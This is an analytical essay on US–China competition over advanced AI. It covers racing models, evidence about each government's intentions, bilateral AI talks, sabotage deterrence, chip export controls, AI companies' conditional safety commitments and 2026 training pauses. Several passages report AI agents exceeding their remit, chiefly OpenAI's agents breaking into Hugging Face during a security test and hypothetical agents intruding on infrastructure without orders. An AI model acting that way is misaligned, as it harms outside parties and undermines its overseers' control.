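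If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team cuts safety in the hope of catching up. A team with capability x chooses a safety level of x/2, and the overall risk of disaster is 1/3, or about 33%. If both capabilities are public, the leader can work out how much safety it must give up to stay ahead. Its safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1, so a leader that is 0.3 ahead runs a 70% risk of disaster. Averaged over all possible leads, the risk is 5/12, or about 42%.

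The risk is sometimes lower when teams know everyone's capability than when they know only their own. With e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, it is 67% in the first case and about 78% in the second, but only 50% when teams know no team's capability, not even their own. Adding competitors usually increases the risk. With five teams instead of two in the first example, the risk when no capabilities are known rises from zero to 60%.

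In the model, overrating a rival is also dangerous. If the leader is 0.8 ahead but thinks it is only 0.2 ahead, it accepts an 80% risk of disaster when a 20% risk would have been enough to win. Americans who believed in the missile gap similarly overestimated Soviet missile forces.

Kreps's argument for a more transparent race was about the risk of war. Armstrong and colleagues modelled only accidents, leaving out attacks and agreements on precautions. Both can be right, in which case a government that publishes its progress may reduce the risk of war but give its rival a reason to take fewer safety precautions.

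### When a pause is worth more than racing

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) replaces the sliding scale of safety with a choice between racing and pausing. Two states compete to build superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control of its AI, a figure the researchers based on expert surveys, while a state that pauses and still wins has no such risk.

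The outcome depends on four quantities. The capability gap, Δ, is how far ahead the leader is. The winner's advantage, W, ranges from 0, when losing safely is as good as winning, to 1, when the winner takes everything. C is the harm both states would suffer from uncontrolled superintelligence, measured against a safe win worth 1. The last, σ, is uncertainty about whether and how anyone can build the technology. In the equations, it determines how much luck, rather than capability, decides who wins.

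Suppose the two states are level, W = 1 and σ = 0.2. If both choose the same policy, each has a 50% chance of winning. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ), or about 2.1, which raises its chance to 68%. When the rival pauses, pausing is therefore worth 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5, and racing is worth

0.68 × (0.85 − 0.15C).

The state should race when C is below 0.76 and pause when C is above it. Racing is worth about 0.53 at C = 0.5 and about 0.48 at C = 1. If the rival races, the state does better by pausing only when C is above about 2.16. The table gives the value of each policy in three cases.

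| C | Pause, rival pauses | Race, rival pauses | Pause, rival races | Race, rival races | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.526 | 0.270 | 0.350 | Race |
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.475 | 0.219 | 0.275 | Do what the rival does |
| 3 | 0.500 | 0.272 | 0.015 | −0.025 | Pause |

A forecast of the rival matters in the middle row, where both states prefer a mutual pause to a mutual race but each loses by pausing alone. A state that believes C = 1 should pause only if it thinks the rival is at least about 70% likely to pause too. At C = 1.5, a 30% chance is enough. A government that takes the danger more seriously can therefore pause with much less confidence that its rival will do the same.

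A capability gap changes the result. With a gap of 0.2 and C = 1, the leader should pause whatever the laggard does, but the laggard should race even if the leader pauses, because cutting corners is its best chance of overtaking. American officials say that the United States is well ahead. If they are right, China has more to gain from racing in this model, and the United States can be cautious at less risk.

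Less uncertainty makes a pause harder to sustain. At σ = 0.1, with the states again level, pausing beats racing only if C exceeds 1.59 when the rival pauses, or about 8.9 when the rival races. This agrees with Armstrong and colleagues' finding that ignorance can be safer.

The model has not been peer reviewed and has some odd features. One state still wins after a mutual pause, so a "pause" here is closer to slow, careful development than to a lasting ban. Both states also put the same value on C. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear losing control, and cite open letters, polls and new AI safety institutes. But the polls are American and most of the institutes are Western, so this evidence is of little use for judging how Beijing sees the danger.

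*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), a RAND paper published in June 2026, models a competition in which the United States and China can also sabotage each other. In a single round, mutual cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each side does better by sabotaging the other regardless of what the other does, so both do it. Root then adds powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the possibility of striking first, and each addition makes the competition worse. Repeated rounds have this effect even though they often help rivals cooperate, since each can punish the other later. Root finds that cooperation becomes possible when the shared risks of misuse, loss of control and proliferation build up over time. Like Roussel and colleagues, he concludes that states may cooperate if they fear the technology enough.

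### Is Beijing racing for general AI?

Many American arguments against slowing down, including those that AI companies make, assume that China is racing towards general AI and would not stop. This assumption combines claims about what China wants, how hard it is trying, and what it would do if the United States held back, and the evidence for each is different.

In 2017, the Chinese government set a goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025, however, concentrate on using AI in industry, science and public services. They aim for more than 70% adoption of AI agents and smart devices by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030. China could meet these ambitious goals without building superintelligence.

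Chinese companies speak more openly about general AI. DeepSeek's founder has called it his company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, announced a roadmap to superintelligence. According to Roussel and colleagues, the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, cited Wu's roadmap and the more than $53 billion behind it as a reason not to pause alone. That money was a three-year budget for cloud computing and AI infrastructure in general, while Amazon planned to spend about $100 billion in 2025, much of it on AI. Wu's announcement is good evidence of what Alibaba wants but weaker evidence of the risks China's leaders would take.

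China's purchases of chips are ambiguous too. Its low orders are evidence against a short sprint to superintelligence, but they fit a long race quite well. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, describing a "paucity of orders" from China for the H200, the most advanced Nvidia chip it could buy under licence. He thought China was trying to develop its own chips and was probably many years behind. A government trying to reach superintelligence as fast as possible would have reason to buy every H200 it could get, whereas one preparing for a long race might prefer to build up its own chipmakers, even if its AI developers had less computing power for a while.

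Chinese leaders also call for restraint. Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping told President Trump in November that the two countries should guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control. Such statements deserve little weight on their own, because a country that is behind would benefit if its rival slowed down, whether or not it planned to slow down itself. However, Kitsch Liao, a China specialist at the Atlantic Council, says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the Chinese military has sought to use AI to make decisions faster than its adversaries.

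The evidence suggests that China wants to lead in AI and avoid depending on American chips, but it gives much less support to the idea that Beijing has a crash programme for superintelligence. Nobody has good evidence about whether China would slow down if the United States did, because the United States has not tried it. Analysts could learn more if China gave something up, for example by delaying a leading Chinese model over safety concerns or letting foreign inspectors into a data centre.

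### What Beijing has reason to think about Washington

Beijing faces the same problem with more public material to work from, much of it contradictory. *Trump And Xi Agreed AI 'Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous'* (Frudd, 2026) quotes Trump's remark after the November summit that "whoever wins SI wins". Bessent said that the United States "must stay ahead" and that strong American laboratories were its best defence against attacks using Chinese models. VOA reports that at the summit Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that would stifle the technology.

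"SI" is short for super intelligence, the administration's preferred name for AI of any kind. A foreign analyst who doesn't know this could mistake a remark about leading in AI for a commitment to build superintelligence.

Trump has also given Beijing reason to think he will compromise. HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC* reports that he put off tougher chip limits because, he said on 16 November, he did not want to insult China just before visiting. He suggested that Nvidia's Blackwell chips might go to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. But on the same day, his Commerce Department tightened controls on Chinese access to American chips in other countries, with effect from 19 November, the day he met Xi in Shenzhen. Commerce issued the rule, but the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote it, according to Mint's *Trump,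 Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*. The week before, Treasury Secretary Bessent had publicly criticised Commerce for failing to blacklist a company in a chip-smuggling case.

A Chinese analyst could conclude that Washington is determined to hold China back and uses summits to make this easier for Beijing to accept. Another could conclude that American departments are still arguing over policy, and that Beijing can influence it through trade. The two would disagree about whether a Chinese concession on AI could change American policy.

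Official Chinese statements mostly support the first reading but leave room for the second. China's commerce ministry said it was strongly dissatisfied with the November rule and threatened countermeasures. A few days earlier, Foreign Minister Wang Yi had called for more cooperation on AI and opposed what he saw as the habit of treating technology as a security matter, according to VOV's *Trung Quốc lại kêu gọi Mỹ tăng cường hợp tác AI* (2026). Wu Xinbo, an international relations scholar at Fudan University, told Global Times that the Republicans' losses in the midterm elections had not changed Trump's basic approach to China. These are public remarks, several of them in state media, and Chinese leaders may hold harsher or more hopeful views in private.

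In 2016 and 2017 AlphaGo, a system built by Google DeepMind, beat the world's best Go players. Patell and Guest cite a study by Xiao which found that Chinese military researchers consistently linked DeepMind's abilities to the power of the American state. Americans who treat Alibaba's roadmap as the Chinese government's plan make a similar inference. So a company that announces an ambitious goal to impress investors may lead the other country's government to expect a national programme.

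### The AI dialogue agreed in September 2026

The two governments held their first formal dialogue on AI in September 2026, during a round of trade talks in the United States, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Washington that month, both governments announced a regular dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except for the dialogue's name. It is the "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in the American text and the "AI Dialogue" in the Chinese one.

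Neither text says what counts as an incident. In The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, the investor Stephen Wu asks whether the term covers a stolen model, an intrusion that used AI or a market crash, and who would answer in each country. The same article quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche on a more urgent case. If one country's AI agents broke into the other's sensitive infrastructure without orders, neither government would have a clear way to convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. A hotline would let a government explain quickly, but a government that had ordered the attack would give the same explanation. The hotline will help most if the two sides also agree on what evidence they would hand over, such as the agents' activity logs.

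玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, an article from a social media account affiliated with China's state broadcaster, describes what Chinese officials wanted from the next round. They hoped to agree on what counts as a major risk, include more countries, and set rules for reporting incidents, including deadlines, the information to share, and consequences for a government that fails to report. China would take a real risk by accepting such rules for its own laboratories, so its agreement would be better evidence of restraint than a speech. Bessent's stated aims were more modest, as he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models and for keeping humans in command.

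After the Shenzhen summit, Bessent announced that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions made by AI. VOA notes that no written statement released after the talks included this agreement. When Xi and President Biden agreed in 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their published accounts. An oral understanding reported by one side is weaker evidence than a published one, because the two leaders may remember different commitments and neither would lose much by breaking it.

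Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng lead both the AI dialogue and the trade talks. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* reports that the two sides scheduled the next round of the dialogue for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade mechanism. This arrangement gives the AI talks senior attention but ties them to a trade truce that runs until 10 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. A tariff dispute could halt discussion of AI incidents when the two governments trust each other least. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thought Trump's confidence in the American lead made him more willing to talk, but considered an arms-control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

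### Would either side attack the other's AI projects?

A state that plans to win the race by staying ahead assumes that its rival will accept losing. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the rival would not. They proposed a form of deterrence called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, in which states would sabotage any rival's bid for AI dominance. They might start by secretly corrupting a training run, then launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and finally bomb it. Because each state would expect this, none would try for dominance. The name is modelled on mutual assured destruction, the idea that nuclear powers do not attack each other because both would be destroyed.

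In nuclear deterrence, a state retaliates after an attack that everyone can see, but a state that relies on MAIM has to act before the harm occurs, based on a forecast of its rival's research. It must notice the dangerous project in time, be able to damage it badly enough, and be willing to risk what the rival might do in response. The rival must believe all this, and also that its data centres will be safe if it holds back.

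These conditions conflict. Sabotage is least likely to start a war if the victim mistakes it for a technical fault, but a state can't be deterred by sabotage it doesn't know about. If the saboteur makes its threat explicit, the rival can harden its data centres, spread its computing across more sites or hide its best work. The threat also depends on both sides agreeing on what counts as a bid for dominance, which is difficult when companies routinely train larger models. In Root's one-round game the two states actually sabotage each other, whereas Hendrycks and his co-authors hope the threat alone will be enough.

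In the running example, a preventive attack brings a gain of 10 if the rival gives up its project, which has probability p, and a loss of 30 otherwise. Suppose that a rival left alone has probability r of gaining a decisive advantage and using it, with a loss of 100 for the attacker. Doing nothing is then worth −100r. If an attack removes this danger whether or not the rival retaliates, it is still worth 40p − 30. At p = 0.5 this is −10, so attacking is the better choice when r is above 0.1.

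If a rival that resists also rebuilds its project, the danger remains and r has to be above 0.2. If it responds with a major war, and the loss is 300 instead of 30, the attack is worth 5 − 150 = −145 even before counting that danger, which is worse than a certain loss of 100. An attack on a nuclear-armed rival's data centres therefore makes sense only to leaders who are confident that the rival will not hit back hard. Their confidence would be a forecast of resolve based on very little experience.

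States have sometimes attacked rivals' nuclear programmes and sometimes decided not to. The Kennedy administration considered destroying China's nuclear weapons programme and in 1963 sounded out the Soviet Union about stopping it, but Moscow was not interested. The Johnson administration decided in 1964 not to attack, and China tested its first bomb that October. Israel bombed an Iraqi reactor in 1981, after which Iraq enlarged its secret nuclear programme. A computer worm called Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, wrecked about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2010. Iran replaced them and did not go to war. None of the targets had nuclear weapons, so these cases are a poor guide to what China or the United States would do to each other.

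Specialists disagree widely about the danger of a preventive attack. Patell and Guest place Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and Burdette and colleagues at RAND at the low end. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, also at RAND, proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead of threats of preventive war. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) also argue that the United States should focus on avoiding disaster rather than on winning the race. Whichever view of the danger is right, a plan that counts on the rival not attacking relies on an assumption. That assumption is most likely to be wrong when the plan is succeeding, because a rival has the most to fear when it is about to lose.

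### Why restraint is hard to promise

A state that is ahead could lower r by convincing its rival that it would not use its lead to threaten the rival's survival. Patell and Guest studied how the United States might do this. One problem, which they call power shift, is that AI could increase what a government gains by breaking a promise. A penalty of 20 for breaking a treaty will deter a government that would gain 10 by breaking it, but not if a breakthrough raises that gain to 100. An aggressive government could behave well until the breakthrough, so a government's good behaviour now is weak evidence of what it will do later.

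The other problem is type shift, a change in the intentions behind the promise. Elections bring new people to power, and current leaders may become more ambitious as dominance gets closer. Suppose China trusted the current administration completely but saw a 20% chance at each presidential election of a government that would exploit a decisive lead. Over three elections, the chance of at least one such government would be 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. China can therefore still have this worry even after a signal that reveals a great deal about the leaders who sent it.

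Public promises are especially weak here, because American voters may not mind a broken promise to an adversary if the United States gains from it. Other countries could respond by refusing to cooperate in future, but a state with overwhelming power might no longer need them. Patell and Guest therefore also consider "foreclosure guarantees", steps that would make it very difficult or impossible for the United States to threaten a rival's survival even if it later wanted to. Some of these steps depend on technology that does not exist yet.

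However, a promise of restraint could prevent a war even if it only partly persuades Beijing. The rival may doubt that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States is about to get one, or that the United States would use it to destroy a rival. If it puts these chances at 0.5, 0.6 and 0.5, r is 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.15, which is above the limit of 0.1 in the first version of the example, and the rival attacks. If signals of restraint lower the last figure to 0.3, r falls to 0.09 and attacking is no longer worthwhile. A boast that the winner of the race wins everything could raise the last figure and help to start a war.

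Patell and Guest note that the United States at times designed its Cold War nuclear forces to keep relations with the Soviet Union stable rather than to win a nuclear war. The United States did this for its own safety, and Patell and Guest defend restraint in AI on the same grounds.

### The countries that supply the chips

The United States assumes that other countries will help enforce its export controls on China. It can act alone to restrict American products such as Nvidia chips. Restricting the machines and components that its allies make is harder, although it can threaten to restrict the American parts inside them. Several third parties have adopted much of the American position, but each has a reason not to adopt all of it.

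| Third party | What it supplies | How far it has gone | What holds it back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML's lithography machines, which print circuits on chips | Withheld the most advanced type from China from 2019 and required licences for some older types from 2023 | China brought in more than a third of ASML's sales in 2024 |
| Japan | Chipmaking equipment and chemicals | Required export licences for 23 types of equipment from July 2023, without naming China | Its equipment makers sell heavily to China and its industry needs Chinese minerals |
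| South Korea | Most of the high-speed memory that AI chips need | Its companies have largely followed American rules | Samsung and SK Hynix own large memory plants in China |
| Taiwan | Nearly all of the most advanced AI chips, made by TSMC | Put the Chinese chip companies Huawei and SMIC on its export-control list in June 2025 | Its economy is closely tied to China's, and China claims the island |
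| Gulf states | Energy, money and sites for large data centres | The Emirati company G42 removed Chinese equipment to win American partners | They want to keep trading with both powers |

"Holding to the controls" is therefore a matter of degree. The Netherlands could refuse to sell China new machines but let ASML repair the old ones. Licensing rules can also take effect late, and Chinese companies bought large numbers of Dutch machines before the 2023 restrictions fully applied. Even a willing government may fail to stop every sale. In 2024 investigators found TSMC-made components, apparently ordered through an intermediary, in a Huawei AI processor, although TSMC had stopped supplying Huawei in 2020.

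Washington has tended to assume that these countries will follow under enough pressure, and between 2019 and 2025 they mostly did. Beijing seems to assume that they follow because of American pressure rather than their own fear of Chinese AI, and that it can therefore sway them by punishing compliance. It tried this with the Netherlands in 2025. In September the Dutch government took control of Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker based there, and China blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factories. European carmakers soon warned of shortages, and in November the Dutch suspended their order. The dispute showed other governments the economic harm a Chinese response might do, but it was about ordinary car chips, so it doesn't show that the Dutch would give way on ASML's machines.

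The Gulf states depend on American goodwill in a different way. In November 2025 the United States allowed G42 and Humain, a Saudi company, to buy up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips each. The approval gives the Gulf states a reason to keep the chips away from China, but it also gives them computing power that Washington cannot supervise as closely as it could at home. Data centres there are also at risk because they are within range of Iranian missiles and drones, as Iran's attacks on all six Gulf states in 2026 showed.

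Washington now relies less on some of the governments that host data centres. HeadTopics reports that the November 2026 rule requires licences for shipments of advanced chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, because Chinese companies could otherwise use data centres there to get around the controls. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt. The exemption assumes that American companies, which earn money from every customer they accept, will police those customers better than neutral governments would.

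## How AI companies judge whether their rivals will slow down

Several AI companies have included their guesses about competitors in their safety frameworks, which set out the dangerous abilities they test for and the safeguards they require before training or releasing a model. In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic also paused or delayed some of their training, which gave rivals better evidence for judging them than their statements did.

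### Promises that depend on competitors

Anthropic's old policy, as Williams and Freund describe it in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, matched levels of capability with the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable, and committed the company to pausing if it lacked them. That commitment applied regardless of what competitors did. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force from 24 February, ended it. Anthropic now separates the safeguards it plans to adopt in any case from a stricter set that it recommends to the whole industry. It writes of the stricter set that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally." It argues that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had not happened yet, so the change rested on a forecast.

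Anthropic still commits to delay in two cases, both involving "highly capable" models. Version 3.0 defines these for now as models that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will wait until it can argue strongly that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their safeguards before continuing.

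That leaves out what is probably the most likely case, a close competitor whose safeguards are poor or unknown. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in November that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to an Associated Press report carried by WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. So the clause about being in the lead will seldom apply.

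The other clause is also demanding, because it requires Anthropic to have strong evidence about every such competitor. Suppose there are four, and each has a 90% chance of having strong safeguards, independently of the rest. All four will have them 0.9⁴ = 66% of the time. But if Anthropic can get strong evidence about a safe competitor only half the time, it will have that evidence for all four only 0.45⁴ = 4% of the time. The commitment would almost never bind, even though all four competitors would usually have strong safeguards.

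Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and at the "Critical" level it needs safeguards during development too. But if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI says it "may adjust" its requirements. It would first have to confirm that the danger had really changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm, and stay more protective than the other developer.

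When a company cannot find out what a rival is doing, the two policies therefore have opposite effects. OpenAI's safeguards stay unchanged, while Anthropic has to keep its basic safeguards but has not promised to wait for the stricter ones.

Google DeepMind's clause is the vaguest. In the February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, the company recommended some safeguards for the industry as a whole, and said its own adoption of them might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

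| Clause | What the company has to know | How it could find out |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic delays if it is well ahead | Whether any competitor will soon have a highly capable model | Tests of released models and outside reviews help, but a competitor's best model may be unreleased |
| Anthropic delays if its competitors are safe | Whether every such competitor can show that it has contained catastrophic risk | Published risk reports and reviewers with inside access, though one secretive competitor leaves the question open |
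| OpenAI may relax its safeguards | Whether a competitor has released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | OpenAI can test the released system itself |
| Google DeepMind may hold off on some safeguards | Whether other developers adopt similar ones | Published frameworks show what they promise, and audits could show what they do |

Companies can also rewrite these documents. Critics of Anthropic's change pointed out that if the company had always meant its promise to depend on others, it could have written that from the start. Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it remained free to pause whenever it chose, and by July its *Responsible Scaling Policy* included a line that it "would strongly consider" pausing in cases the clauses do not cover. A competitor learns something about Anthropic's intentions from that line, but Anthropic faces no penalty if it considers a pause and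 decides against it.

Anthropic's procedure for going ahead may matter more than its promises to wait, because management has to write down its forecast of rivals and others get a chance to object. If the risk from the whole industry is high and Anthropic justifies continuing partly because other companies' systems pose the danger anyway, it has to set out what it knows about competitors' models and safeguards. When this argument plays a major role, the decision needs approval from both the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body meant to hold Anthropic to its public mission.

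### What the pauses of 2026 cost

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a security test. OpenAI also had early evidence that its next model, Astra, might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, gives both as reasons for slowing down. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that it also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold.

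The big run restarted ten days later and Astra's release began on 3 September, so the pause was short. OpenAI's new monitoring was probably a bigger sacrifice. It adds about 20% to the computing needed and is mandatory for the most capable training runs, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. A company that wanted only good publicity would have little reason to keep using that much extra computing. But OpenAI also had to stop its agents from attacking outsiders, whatever its competitors did. The monitoring is therefore good evidence that OpenAI took the danger seriously, but weaker evidence that it would let rivals gain on it.

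In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff that he might coordinate a voluntary pause with rival companies (Siddiqui, 2026, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*). On 12 September Amodei published an essay, "We Must Pace the Frontier", that called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordination between companies on the pace of development, and global cooperation. Anthropic unilaterally committed to bringing in outside evaluators, and Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model over safety and security concerns.

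Public statements are weak evidence of whether a company will slow down, because an executive can endorse a slowdown, or sign an open letter such as "Pacing the Frontier", and keep every training run on schedule. Zuckerberg's doubts didn't commit Meta to anything either, and Meta's delay is better evidence of what it will do. Letting in evaluators is more informative, because people with the "employee-like access" that Amodei wants could discover a secret training run or a neglected safeguard, so a company that plans to cheat has reason to keep them out. A pledge to let them in becomes strong evidence only once they have arrived and can publish what they find.

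Later in September OpenAI suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote in November that this had hurt the company's competitive position. Infobae's *OpenAI sobre la superinteligencia* (2026) reports that they cited the suspension to show how hard such decisions are when a company does not know whether other laboratories apply comparable standards. Outsiders cannot easily judge how much OpenAI lost. Earlier in September, Astra had been so popular that OpenAI stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription, to save computing power for existing ones. A company that short of chips may lose less by pausing a training run, because it can use some of the freed chips to serve customers.

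While OpenAI paused, Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announced Gemini 4 eight days later, although both companies had presumably trained those models well before. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, then reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Judged by that report, Anthropic was accelerating while its chief executive asked the industry to slow down. But Anthropic had invited METR in, which a company trying to mislead its rivals would hardly have done.

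On 30 November Anthropic announced a delay of its own. It moved pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to work on safety and security (Lotz (2026), *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). More than 100 employees would move to safety work (Constantin (2026), *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*). If Anthropic is three months ahead of its nearest American competitor, a six-week delay would use up half of that lead. Amodei said the delay would last longer if he was not satisfied by January.

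This was the biggest public sacrifice by a leading developer that autumn apart from OpenAI's second pause. But it came two months after that pause, and Amodei explained it as holding Anthropic "to a higher standard of safety," so it is weak evidence that one company's restraint leads another to slow down. It does make it much harder to defend the claim that no competitor would ever give up time for safety.

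The running example shows how such evidence could change a decision. Suppose a company gains 10 if it speeds up and its competitor drops back, but loses 30 if the competitor keeps pace. If the company puts the chance of the competitor dropping back at 0.6, speeding up is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 30 = −6. If the company holds back, it loses 10 if the competitor presses on and nothing if the competitor also slows down. If s is the chance that the competitor also slows down, holding back is worth −10(1 − s), which is better than −6 when s is above 0.4.

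In an example with invented figures, a company that puts the probability s that its competitor would reciprocate restraint at 0.3 will speed up. If the competitor calls for a slowdown, as perhaps 90% of competitors that would reciprocate and 80% of those that would not might do, s rises only to 0.27/(0.27 + 0.56), or about 0.33, and the company still speeds up. If the competitor instead pauses a major training run, as perhaps 60% of the first group and 30% of the second would, s rises to 0.18/(0.18 + 0.21), or about 0.46, and holding back becomes the better choice. The main difficulty is that some companies that would not reciprocate also pause, perhaps because their chips are busy or their AI agents have just attacked somebody. The more often that happens, the less a rival can infer from a pause about how the company would respond to restraint.

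Altman and Brockman want to make it easier for AI companies to judge their rivals. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, they propose shared standards, based partly on perplexity, so that careful developers do not fall behind. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score is better. OpenAI decided to publish its own progress even though the information is competitively sensitive. But two companies' scores are comparable only if they test on the same text in the same way. Perplexity also does not measure a company's safeguards, which Anthropic and OpenAI would need to know about to apply their own clauses.

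### The argument that China would not slow down

Amodei rejects a full stop to AI development partly because, as he said in November, "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first." Other companies make the same argument when they lobby Washington. In March 2025 OpenAI cited Chinese competition when it asked the White House for federal rules that would override state AI laws and for freedom to train on copyrighted works. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that the United States should sell more chips to China because restrictions help Chinese chipmakers such as Huawei grow. Anthropic has cited the same race when asking for tighter restrictions on chip sales.

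Each request suited the company that made it. Looser copyright rules help a company that trains on other people's work, and Nvidia earns money from selling chips. The argument's defenders point out that a claim can serve a company's interests and still be true, so those interests are a reason to check the argument rather than reject it.

They also have a better reply, which does not depend on Beijing's aims. The evidence about those aims is thin, but Chinese companies could catch up during a long American pause just by working at their present speed. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at no more than six to 12 months in most cases, so a two-year pause would eliminate it even if China's leaders never noticed the opportunity or started a crash programme.

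I find no way around that reply for long pauses, but it does much less against short ones.

A six-week delay uses less than a quarter of a six-month lead over China. The nearest competitor of an American company is usually another American company, so a law that bound all American companies could remove most of the pressure to rush without any promise from Beijing. Amodei draws roughly this conclusion, and wants the government to block the training or deployment of models that reach certain capability levels without matching improvements in safety. Someone more worried about China could answer that nobody knows exactly how long the lead is, and that Congress might not repeal such a law in time if China caught up.

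### Investors and suppliers

A company planning a delay also has to forecast how its investors will react. Anthropic announced its delay less than two weeks after going public in the largest initial public offering on record, and its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement. One day's trading is weak evidence, because other news may have moved the price, but investors did not obviously punish the delay. If they come to reward such announcements, a delay will cost a company less, and its rivals will learn less from it about the company's resolve.

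Suppliers of computing power are rarely neutral. Google competes with Anthropic, owns part of it, and sells it computing power. By late 2025, OpenAI had committed to spending about $1.4 trillion on computing over eight years, and a company with contracts like these may owe the money even if it stops training models. A cloud provider could also rent the idle chips to a competitor, so a company needs to know who would get its unused capacity before it pauses.

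### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how quickly a government can turn from a third party into an opponent. During negotiations over a contract worth up to $200 million, the Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to let the military use it for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons.

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label previously kept for foreign adversaries, and required military contractors to cut commercial ties with it, as Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government’s Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* recounts. These measures went beyond the mildest response, which would have been to buy from another company.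 Companies with no part in the dispute had to choose between Anthropic and the Pentagon, so an estimate that covered only the loss of the contract would have missed most of the damage.

The government punished Anthropic and depended on it in the same months. Days before the supply risk designation, Hegseth had proposed using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its technology, according to MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal*, and officials later discussed working with the company on its Mythos model. The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight* cites reporting that the Pentagon kept using Claude in its bombing campaign in Iran.

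Courts have split over whether Anthropic can be labelled a supply chain risk. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the designation was "illegal and baseless" retaliation for the company's public criticism. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different rule. The majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble, but held that the question was "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. The Pentagon can therefore keep Claude out of its own work and the work contractors do for it, but the rest of the federal government may still use Claude.

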